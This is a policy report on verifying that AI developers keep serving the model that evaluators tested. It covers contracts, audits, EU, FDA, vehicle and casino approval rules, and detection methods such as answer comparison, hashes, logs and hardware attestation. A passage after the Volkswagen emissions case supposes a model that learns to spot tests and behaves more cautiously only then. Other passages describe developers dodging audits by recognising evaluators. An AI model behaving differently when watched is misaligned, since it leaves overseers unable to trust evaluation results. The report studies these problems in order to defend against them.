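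Investors could sue under Rule 10b-5, the US rule against securities fraud, which bars materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. They must also show, among other things, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss. American courts often regard general statements of principle as too vague to support a fraud claim. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had violated.

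A statement that outside experts had tested the released version would be more specific, but the investors would still have to link the difference between versions to a fall in the share price. That would be difficult for change (b). It would be easier for change (c) if the retrained model had caused a serious incident.

### What API customers get

A customer with a contract must find a term that the developer has broken, but does not have to prove deception. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) compared the public terms and documentation of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 29 October 2026, none of their contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. Every contract let the provider change or discontinue the service.

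The companies offer customers more in their documentation than in their contracts, but the documented notice periods mostly apply to withdrawing a model rather than changing it.

| Provider | Minimum notice for generally available models | Notice given for a model in Facchini's study | What the contract provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised variants | GPT-4.1: three months | OpenAI may update its services; the customer may leave if functionality falls materially |
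| Mistral | Six months | Mistral Large 2411: three months | Reasonable notice before discontinuation, with no number of days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still available | Anthropic may end the contract on 30 days' notice |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days before a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only a removal date | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: three and a half months | Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability |

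OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice period stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for shortening it. Customers would find it hard to enforce the full period against either company, because both can edit their policies at any time. Anthropic's guarantee about weights has the same weakness. To sue for breach of contract, a customer would first have to show that the documentation was part of the contract.

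Developers may also keep a name while replacing the model behind it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and, eight weeks later, on 8 October, began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This resembles change (c) more closely than GPT-5.6 Cyber does, because customers could keep using the old name. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but customers who had not read it would have had to notice the change another way.

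Anthropic's documentation also contains an example of change (a). On 1 July 2026 the company redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which its guarantee about weights allows. Facchini found that four of the six companies offer fixed version names, but only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model itself will not change.

A customer with more bargaining power can ask for better terms. In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to include continued testing and monitoring in their AI contracts, and to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. Once a contract includes the notice term, the vendor must disclose these additions, but it could argue that retraining an existing model adds no new feature.

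FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, also requires providers to report significant changes. It focuses mainly on the security of government data, so new post-training on the same servers might not count as significant, even if it made the model much more capable. An agency that wants to be told about change (c) should therefore mention retraining explicitly in its contract.

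### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini also tested how long an audit result remains accurate when a provider controls the model. This matters legally because New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The result serves as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period in the table.

The study imitated an investment fund that uses a language model to choose start-ups. Each request contained a business pitch and a founder's profile, and the model had to decide whether to invest and how many euros. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The names suggested different genders and origins, and the university was either prestigious, such as Harvard, or less so, such as the University of Utah. Each model answered each of the 216 combinations 25 times, or 5,400 requests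 per pitch. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

Only one of the four models from 2025, a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used. OpenAI has since scheduled the GPT-4.1 version for shutdown in January 2027.

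GPT-4.1 received the same prompts in both years, but its biases changed. In 2025 it gave founders from prestigious universities €16,950 more on average, and in 2026 the gap was €12,966. To compare effects, Facchini divided each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts varied. On that scale, the university effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to about zero.

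Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). A repeat of the test five weeks later gave a university effect of 0.38, almost the same as in September, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

The newer models generally still favoured prestigious universities, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's old model had funded founders from those universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received funding, the gap in the average amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk greatly, when much of it had moved into the decision to invest.

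Facchini concludes that this bias is shared by a whole class of models, while an audit describes one model on one date. The university effect was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In a further test of six models on six pitches, it was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. But the individual measurements did not transfer reliably between models.

### How far the result reaches

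The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than the headline result suggests. None of the nine effects tested remained significant individually after the strictest correction for multiple testing, so the study shows that the overall pattern changed, but not which part. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model answered, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that time. Facchini can therefore show that requests to the same model name produced different results, but not whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the filters or the serving software.

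The rise in Claude Fable 5.1's university effect, from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name, is also hard to interpret. If Anthropic kept its promise about weights, the rise must have come from another part of the configuration or from chance. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, which is not enough to measure the normal variation between runs.

Other limits affect the study's wider conclusions. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, it compares an old model in 2025 with a new one in 2026, so it cannot separate the effect of replacing the model from the effects of other changes during the year. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and did not check how people perceive the founders' names. One person classified the companies' documents with help from a language model. Private contracts with large customers may contain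 stronger terms. The study covers a single task and did not test any dangerous capability.

### Audits triggered by changes

Facchini proposes a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a set date. Providers would have to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable, and identify the model in every response. Customers would record that information and treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason to test again.

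This would work well for Google's redirect, which had a date and a new model name, but less well for changes to filters or serving software, which providers often do not date. Relying on fingerprints alone would trigger too many audits, since Ristea and Mavroudis found more than three new fingerprints a day for GPT-4.1. A bias test of 5,400 automated requests might be cheap enough to repeat often, but trials with human experts in biology or cybersecurity are not. A workable rule would need to distinguish the changes that matter, and customers can't identify those without information from the provider.

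Facchini also proposes auditing a whole class of models, so that the evidence remains useful when a provider replaces one of them. This suits a bias that persists from one generation to the next, but it is a poor way to keep a safety finding up to date. A finding that a model cannot help with a cyberattack may stop being true as soon as its developer makes it more capable.

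## Products whose approval is tied to one version

Regulators of medical devices, cars and slot machines already deal with software that changes after approval, and the EU will soon apply similar rules to some AI systems. All tie approval to particular software, but they differ in how much the maker may change before the product needs another review.

### High-risk AI systems in the EU

The AI Act classes an AI system as *high-risk* if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's page *Article 43*, requires a new assessment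 after a "substantial modification", even if the existing customer just keeps using the system.

The AI Act defines "substantial modification", while SB 53 leaves a similar phrase undefined. Under Article 3(23), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives the examples of a new operating system or software architecture, and treats the changed system as a new AI system. By contrast, when a developer retrains its own general-purpose model, the law almost never treats the result as a new model.

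Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. For example, a bank's credit-scoring system might adjust itself every month to new repayment data. Those adjustments do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them and their effect on performance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, but the definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider planned for, so a scheduled update to a system that does not keep learning may not count as one either.

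For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider of biometric systems must use a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to certify products, if the relevant technical standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets the notified body run its own tests and, if every other reasonable method has failed, examine the trained model and its parameters. The certificate must include "the data necessary for the identification of the AI system". A hash would meet that description, though the annex does not require one.

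The provider must then tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, and it may run further tests during its periodic audits. This is stricter than the Code of Practice for general-purpose models because "could affect" is a lower threshold than "materially undermined", and because an outsider decides what a reported change requires. If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

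None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, so a major update could bring it under the Act.

### Why the rules do not reach the model itself

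High-risk status applies to an AI system with a particular purpose, and a general-purpose model is only a component of such a system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A developer's own chatbot has an interface and is therefore a system, but a general assistant is not high-risk unless its developer intends it for one of the listed uses.

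The rules could still affect hosted models through the companies that build on them. Suppose a company's hiring tool had used Gemini 3.7 Flash when Google began redirecting requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. After December 2027, the company would have to work out whether such a switch was a substantial modification of its tool, even though it had not changed the tool itself. Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, requires the company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. The Omnibus also makes a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The article does not mention notice of model changes, but a company could hardly meet its duties without it. Customers would then have a legal argument for the term that Facchini could not find in any provider's public contract.

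The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Office can inspect the developer's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to retain data and documents. If the developer refuses an ordered inspection, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily turnover. A retention order could preserve the serving logs that the chapter on general-purpose models does not require. The Office holds these powers to enforce the rules on systems, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which arguably include enforcing the duties on models.

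If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the AI Office must arrange the assessment before release. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an official test of a frontier developer's own product before launch, but it will apply mainly to biometric systems.

### Medical software with a plan for changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including software that reads scans. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, which is impractical for software that is retrained regularly. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the maker seek advance approval for planned changes through a *predetermined change control plan*.

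The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the maker can release the listed updates without another submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the maker must follow the plan exactly, because the plan becomes part of the device's description. A change needs a new submission if the plan does not list it or if it fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

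For example, a company might sell software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still catches at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company can immediately release a retrained version that catches 93%, but not one that catches 88%. A version that also looks for tumours needs a new submission however well it performs, because the plan did not mention tumours.

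The FDA reviews the test and the pass mark in advance, the maker tests each update, and FDA inspectors can later ask for the records. The inspectors do not routinely compare the software in a hospital with an approved copy. If the maker releases a change without a required new submission, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated or misbranded, which can lead to a warning letter, a recall or seizure.

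The conditions a developer writes into its Model Report under the EU Code resemble such a plan, but they do not need the AI Office's approval. The Code also lets a developer make any change that does not materially undermine its safety justification. A device maker that relies on a plan may make only the changes the plan describes, so it has a strong reason to describe them precisely.

### Cars with a readable software number

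Carmakers usually sell cars in Europe under *type approval*. An authority approves a vehicle type after tests on representative vehicles, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of vehicles of that type. UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to those vehicles. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, said the regulation's objective is to ensure that the software "is and stays compliant" with the approval.

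The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, the "RX Software Identification Number", where X stands for the number of another UN regulation, such as the one on steering. The manufacturer assigns an RXSWIN to the software that matters for approval under that regulation. According to the text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an update then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects an approved system or adds a function. It must also consider whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle.
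2. If the vehicle type's technical performance or approval documents change, the manufacturer notifies the approval authority. The authority either accepts that the vehicle still complies or asks for another test report.
3. If the change leads to a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the RXSWIN.
4. The manufacturer records the software versions before and after the update in a register that authorities can audit, together with data such as hashes for checking the files.

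An inspector can read a car's RXSWIN through its standard diagnostic port and look it up in the register. The number alone does not identify every file, because an update that leaves the approval unaffected can keep the old number. The register links the number to the exact software. A new RXSWIN means that the approval has changed. OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" was also a readable label, but outsiders could not tell what a new fingerprint meant.

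The regulation's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters. A similar definition for AI could cover edits to a system prompt, such as those that altered Grok's behaviour in 2025 without changing its weights.

Much of the supervision concerns the manufacturer's procedures. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the assessment as based on audits, unlike assessment under conventional vehicle rules. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, valid for up to three years, and the authority may check compliance at any time. It can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements, and can also withdraw a vehicle type's approval. *UN Regulation No 156*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires manufacturers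 to keep the material they opened for inspection until at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

A weakness of the system is that it relies on the manufacturer to assign the number, compute the hashes and make the first judgement about whether an update matters. The inspector relies on the number the car reports, so the regulation requires protection against unauthorised changes to it, but this is aimed at tampering by others and would do little against a dishonest manufacturer. The original text also lets manufacturers keep the number off the vehicle if they declare the vehicle's software versions to the authority. Amendments proposed in 2025 seem to make the number harder to avoid. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets them as requiring an RXSWIN for every type approval assessed during an update to a registered vehicle, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that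 system.

### Slot machines and approved signatures

Casino regulators come closest to strictly requiring that the product in use be identical to the one tested. In Nevada, a manufacturer must get approval for a slot machine before casinos can offer it to the public, and again before modifying it. A laboratory examines the program that controls the game and records its *signature*, a hash computed from the approved files. An inspector in the casino can use separate equipment to compute the installed program's signature and compare it with the recorded one. The two will differ if the program has changed at all, even if the change was a harmless repair.

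If the signatures differ, Nevada's agents can seize the machine for examination. Regulators can fine the licence holder responsible or revoke its licence without first showing that the altered program cheated anyone, because running unapproved software is itself a violation.

Checking the signature is also far quicker than checking how a machine behaves. Suppose the payouts of a one-dollar game have a standard deviation of $8. To estimate the average payout to within two cents, with about 95% confidence, an inspector would need to play roughly 640,000 games (2 × 8 ÷ √640,000 = 0.02). Checking the signature takes minutes and covers rare jackpots that the sample might miss. A safety tester checking whether a language model has changed faces a similar choice between sampling its answers and comparing its files.

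Online casinos are a closer parallel to a hosted model, since their games run on the operator's servers. GLI-19, a technical standard that many gambling regulators use, requires the system to compare its critical programs with the approved versions at least once every 24 hours. A third party must also be able to verify these programs without relying on the system's own security software. Software on a company's own servers can therefore be inspected in this way, although a casino's programs are much smaller and change less often than a frontier model's.

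Inspectors must also be trustworthy. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who checked gambling software for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, secretly altered slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised emissions tests in about 482,000 diesel cars. The software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had run and air pressure. It let the emissions controls work fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A signature check would not have exposed this, because the same software ran in both settings.

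Volkswagen's tested cars and customers' cars could contain the same program, including the instructions to run differently on the road, so an inspector comparing their files would have found a match. Volkswagen broke the law because it hid this function from regulators and the cars did not meet the emissions standard in normal use.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation until it admitted the deception. Also in 2014, Volkswagen gave existing cars an update that helped them detect when they were not being tested, but told regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars. A disclosure duty would have helped little if officials had accepted that description. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty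 to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

With a language model, the same problem could arise without any deception by the developer. A model may learn in training to distinguish tests from real requests and behave more cautiously during tests, even though its weights are the same in both cases. A developer that recognised an evaluator's account could also treat its requests differently. A rule requiring the served model to be identical to the tested one therefore needs a second test, the equivalent of testing a car on ordinary roads, in which evaluators send realistic requests through accounts that the developer cannot distinguish from those of its customers.

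### What carries over to a hosted model

The four sets of rules would treat the three changes in the running example quite differently if legislators applied them to frontier models.

| Change | EU high-risk rules | US device plan | Vehicle rules | Slot-machine rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Updated misuse filter | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance | Release if the plan lists it and it passes the agreed tests | Record it; notify the authority if approved performance changes | New approval if the filter is part of the approved program |
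| (b) Lower numerical precision | Same as for (a) | Same as for (a) | Same as for (a) | New approval |
| (c) Post-training that raises capability | New assessment likely if the gain affects compliance or purpose | New submission, unless the plan covers the gain | Notify the authority, which may require new tests | New approval |

Tying approval to one version, as with slot machines, suits a product that rarely needs to change. With a hosted model, this is more practical for the weights than for the safeguards, which need frequent repairs.

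A predetermined plan would suit changes (a) and (b) well. A regulator could agree to let a developer replace a filter if the new one stops at least as many of a fixed, secret set of attacks, or lower the precision if refusal rates stay within a stated margin. Change (c) is harder to plan for. The stroke software has one task and an agreed measure of success, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and new training may improve skills nobody thought to measure. A plan could set ceilings for known dangers such as hacking and require a new assessment if the model exceeded one, but it could not list every acceptable gain.

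The vehicle rules are a useful model for record-keeping. A regulator could require a developer to register each served version with a hash and the date it entered service, and to attach an identifier whose meaning the law defines. Customers and testers would then know from a new identifier that the approved version had changed, without having to investigate every adjustment to the serving software.

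A car or slot machine is outside its maker's control after sale, and an inspector can examine the same object that people use. But a hosted model stays in the developer's data centre. As in the hypothetical EU inquiry, finding the right file there today would not show which version answered customers yesterday. A version register would therefore need evidence that links it to the answers people received.

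## How a duty to serve the tested model could be checked

An outsider with a customer account can check whether a developer is still serving the tested model by comparing the served model's answers with the tested model's. Comparing files, reading serving records and using secure hardware give better evidence, but these methods need the developer's help, which a law would have to require.

### Comparing answers through the public API

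Because a model's answers vary from run to run, an auditor has to compare whole samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, in this case fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue. The auditor collects about ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service under suspicion.
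2. To measure how alike two answers are, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
3. The auditor adds the average similarity between two trusted answers to the average similarity between two suspect ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a trusted answer and a suspect one.
4. The auditor works out how large a result chance alone would produce, for example by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating.

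Suppose two trusted answers agree in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two suspect answers, but a trusted answer and a suspect answer agree in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical models, it would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, or chance of catching a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. They then used it to audit 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

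The method looks promising for change (c), the post-training that raises capability. It detected fine-tuning of a small Llama model on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. The evidence on change (b), the lower numerical precision, is mixed. Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit and 4-bit copies well, but not the step from 32 bits to 16. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the same kind of test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. To detect change (a), the updated misuse filter, auditors would have to add questions that the filter ought to block, because a filter for weapons requests does not react to an encyclopaedia article.

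Newer tests are even cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. An audit took 250 requests. On the four models that the researchers priced, it cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

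The test also reacts to harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but altered its instructions or settings, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the larger alterations, and some models often failed under small ones. A failed audit shows that something in the configuration has changed, but the auditor must still find out what. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, applied the test by Gao and colleagues and cautions that passing it does not certify faithful service either, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

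All these tests need trusted answers for comparison. Anyone can produce them for Llama by running Meta's published weights, but for a hosted model the only source is usually the developer under investigation. Evaluators would have to save a large set of answers while they had access to the tested model, including answers from the version with safeguards that the public would get. Even then, the developer's servers would have processed the questions, so a dishonest developer could tune a later model to give the same answers.

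Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions, so that anyone can repeat the check, while keeping others secret and changing them regularly. If a model still passes the public questions but fails the secret ones, the developer has probably adapted to the test. However, new questions need new trusted answers, which evaluators can get only from a working copy of the tested model.

With such a copy, auditors could also use a more sensitive signal, the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token. Some APIs report these probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software-based evidence, able to reveal quantisation or a minor version change. But the probabilities also vary slightly with the chips and software in use, and a developer can stop reporting them.

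### How many checks are enough

A developer might send only part of its traffic to another model, perhaps a cheaper one. Suppose that it diverts a share *p* of requests, and that auditors can tell with certainty which model answered each of theirs. A single random check misses the diversion with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

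*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of traffic diverted | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, the number of checks needed is close to 3 ÷ *p*. Even 2,995 automated requests are cheap. But the calculation holds only if each check is accurate, the checks are a random sample of the traffic, and the developer does not recognise them.

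The first difficulty is accuracy, because a single answer seldom identifies a model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, five answers were enough to identify the right substitute among 15 candidates only 63% of the time. If a check detects a diverted request half the time, the number of checks needed rises from the 299 in the table to 598.

False alarms are more damaging. If each check wrongly flags the correct model 1% of the time, an auditor who makes 299 checks on an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A single alarm therefore does not prove that the developer substituted another model, and the auditor must look for more alarms than chance would produce. If the developer diverts 1% of requests to another model, the alarm rate rises from 1% to roughly 2%. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 checks, if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest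 developer and a 5% risk of missing the diversion.

Nine perfect checks would be enough to catch a diversion of 30% of requests with 95% probability, but published tests fall well short of that ideal. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which uses requests for random numbers and strings, caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, and only among pairs of models that it could already distinguish well enough. The paper's theory does support the formula's main lesson, that the number of requests needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the diverted share. Cai and colleagues found that their test of answers did no better than chance when a compressed copy of the model supplied 20% of the answers.

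Companies also don't usually divert requests at random. A developer might send long requests, free users or a whole country to a different model, and auditors who all use paid accounts in Washington might never see it. If a developer serves another model to everyone for one day in the year, auditors need 1,092 checks at random times for a 95% chance of landing on that day. One accurate check every day would be certain to find it and would take only 365 requests. Auditors should deliberately spread their checks over dates, regions, account types and kinds of request.

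If the developer recognises the auditors, it can give them the tested model every time, so no number of checks is enough. Ristea and Mavroudis want auditors to blend into ordinary traffic by varying their locations, accounts and patterns of use. They still regard outside tests mainly as a way to detect unintended change, and think it is much harder to prove a change that a developer is determined to hide. Cai and colleagues likewise found no software-only method that was reliable against a determined provider.

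### A hash lodged at testing

A check that compares files needs no statistics. When testing begins, the developer computes a hash of the weights and gives it to the evaluator or a regulator. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a public register could include it. Anyone who later has access to the served file can hash it and compare the two hashes. This is quick, since reading a two-terabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes.

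The difficult part is making sure the hash belongs to the model under test. Evaluators who work through an API never see the model file, so a developer could submit the hash of one model and let them test another. Someone independent would have to watch the developer compute the hash on the servers running the test.

A developer could record a hosted model's configuration in a lockfile, a list that software developers use to specify the exact version of each component a program depends on, and which can include a hash for each component. The lockfile could have separate entries for the weights, the system prompt, each filter and the serving software. A single hash of the whole configuration would be of little use, because every repair to a filter would change it. With separate entries, change (a) would alter only one of them. Change (b) would alter the entry for the weights, so a developer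 that planned to serve the model at several levels of precision would need to lodge a hash for each level, and evaluators could test every version before release.

A matching hash still does not show which file answered a particular customer.

### Serving logs

Inspectors need records made at the time to learn what a developer served last month. A useful log entry would give the time, the server, a request number and the hash of the lockfile in force. It could omit the user's question, which would avoid much of the privacy problem. At 200 bytes an entry, a service with a billion requests a day would add 200 gigabytes of logs daily, a modest amount for a company of that size. The developer would have to build logging into every route by which a request can reach a model.

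Inspectors also need a way to detect later edits to the log. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry alters every hash that follows. If the developer sends the latest hash to the regulator each day, it cannot rewrite an earlier day's entries without detection.

The developer could still falsify a log entry when first writing it. Auditors can make this risky by sending requests from ordinary accounts, saving the answers and later asking for the matching log entries. If the log names the tested model but the saved answers resemble another model's, inspectors know which servers and dates to examine. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to user logs, verifiable audits and ways to verify systems that keep changing among its unsolved problems.

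### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Hardware attestation can connect an answer to the weights that produced it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads the weights and serving software into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the hardware whose contents the operator cannot read or alter while it runs.
2. The hardware computes a hash of what the developer loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
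3. The signed report also vouches for a second key, which the protected environment uses to sign each answer.
4. The auditor checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one lodged at testing.

If customers could check the signatures on their own answers, they could detect a developer that recognised the auditor and gave everyone else a different model. An answer from other weights would have a different hash or no valid signature.

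Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. A filter or router outside it could still alter or redirect a request, so a rule would have to require a valid signature on every answer and require filters to run inside the environment. Auditors must also trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. It also could not detect a model that behaved well only during tests, just as a signature check on Volkswagen's cars would not have detected their emissions cheating.

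Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second, against 971 without protection, a loss of under 3%. Users waited 16% longer for the first token. With only one request at a time, speed fell by 15%.

These figures may not hold for a frontier model, which runs on many chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that such protection did not yet cover work spread across several graphics chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. A year later, Ristea and Mavroudis still saw deployment cost as the main limitation, including the engineering effort and a key-management system that did not yet exist for AI.

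Petrie and colleagues propose going further by putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could allow a model to run only on approved chips with specified safeguards, so the hardware would enforce the duty as well as check it. This is a research proposal, and its designers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

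Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. A developer could attach a *zero-knowledge proof* to an answer, showing that weights with the lodged hash produced it from that prompt, without revealing the weights. But the developer would have to generate the proofs, and they would not cover anything outside the proved computation, such as a filter applied afterwards. Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation for large models as substantial, and Ristea and Mavroudis say the field is under active research. For now, such proofs seem better suited to occasional checks on small models than to a service with millions of users.

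### The legal rights behind each check

Of these methods, only comparing answers works without the developer's cooperation, and even that may breach a company's terms of service. A law that imposed the duty would also need to give auditors several rights.

| Legal provision | Evidence it supports | What the law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced access | Comparison of answers | Whether auditors may use ordinary accounts without identifying themselves |
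| Custody of a reference copy | New trusted answers; comparison of hashes | Who holds the copy, and for how long |
| Change and serving logs | The version in use on a given date | Which components to record, and when to send hashes to the regulator |
| On-site inspection | Hashes of loaded files; checks on logging and attestation | How much notice to give, and who chooses the servers |
| Whistleblower channels | Accounts of swaps that the records do not show | Whether engineers who deploy models qualify |
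| Penalties | Complete and truthful records | Whether a missing log is itself a violation |
| Confidentiality | Access to weights, logs and secret questions | What auditors may publish |

The European Commission can already demand access to weights and hosting infrastructure, but its inspectors would need a preserved copy of the tested model or a lodged hash to have something reliable to compare the served weights with. The copy is also the most dangerous item in the table, because anyone who stole it would have a frontier model without its external filters. The developer could keep the copy encrypted in its data centre, with the key split between the developer and the regulator so that neither could open it alone. The lodged hash would reveal whether the copy had been replaced.

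Penalties have to be larger when detection is less likely. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by secretly swapping in a cheaper model. If auditors have a 95% chance of noticing, a fine of about $53 million would remove the expected profit. If they have a 20% chance, the fine must reach $250 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low in either case unless a court counted many violations. The penalty for destroying a log should also be at least as high as the penalty for a swap, or a developer that had swapped models would gain by deleting the evidence.

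An auditor could publish the lodged hash, the dates of the checks and whether the served version matched, while keeping the test questions, the weights and users' data confidential.

### An approval scheme for frontier models

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for the United States that combines many of these rights and is modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A new regulator would have to authorise any training run above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets them. The developer would run the experiments, and the regulator, with full access to the model, would repeat a sample of them, ideally without saying in advance which ones.

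A model that passed would receive a "model deployment card" setting out how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment would be illegal. The regulator would keep inspecting the developer after release and could fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate. This scheme is much closer to a duty to serve the tested model than any existing rule for frontier models.

Even so, *Certified Safe* classes model substitution as a "deep" challenge, meaning one that needs significant further work before the scheme can succeed. It suggests hardware verification and model identifiers, but acknowledges that identifiers may not stop a developer that intends to cheat. It also notes that a company must train the substitute first, and that large training runs are hard to hide. This is reassuring about an entirely new model, but it helps little with change (c), which may use a small fraction of the original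 computing power, and not at all with change (b), which involves no training.

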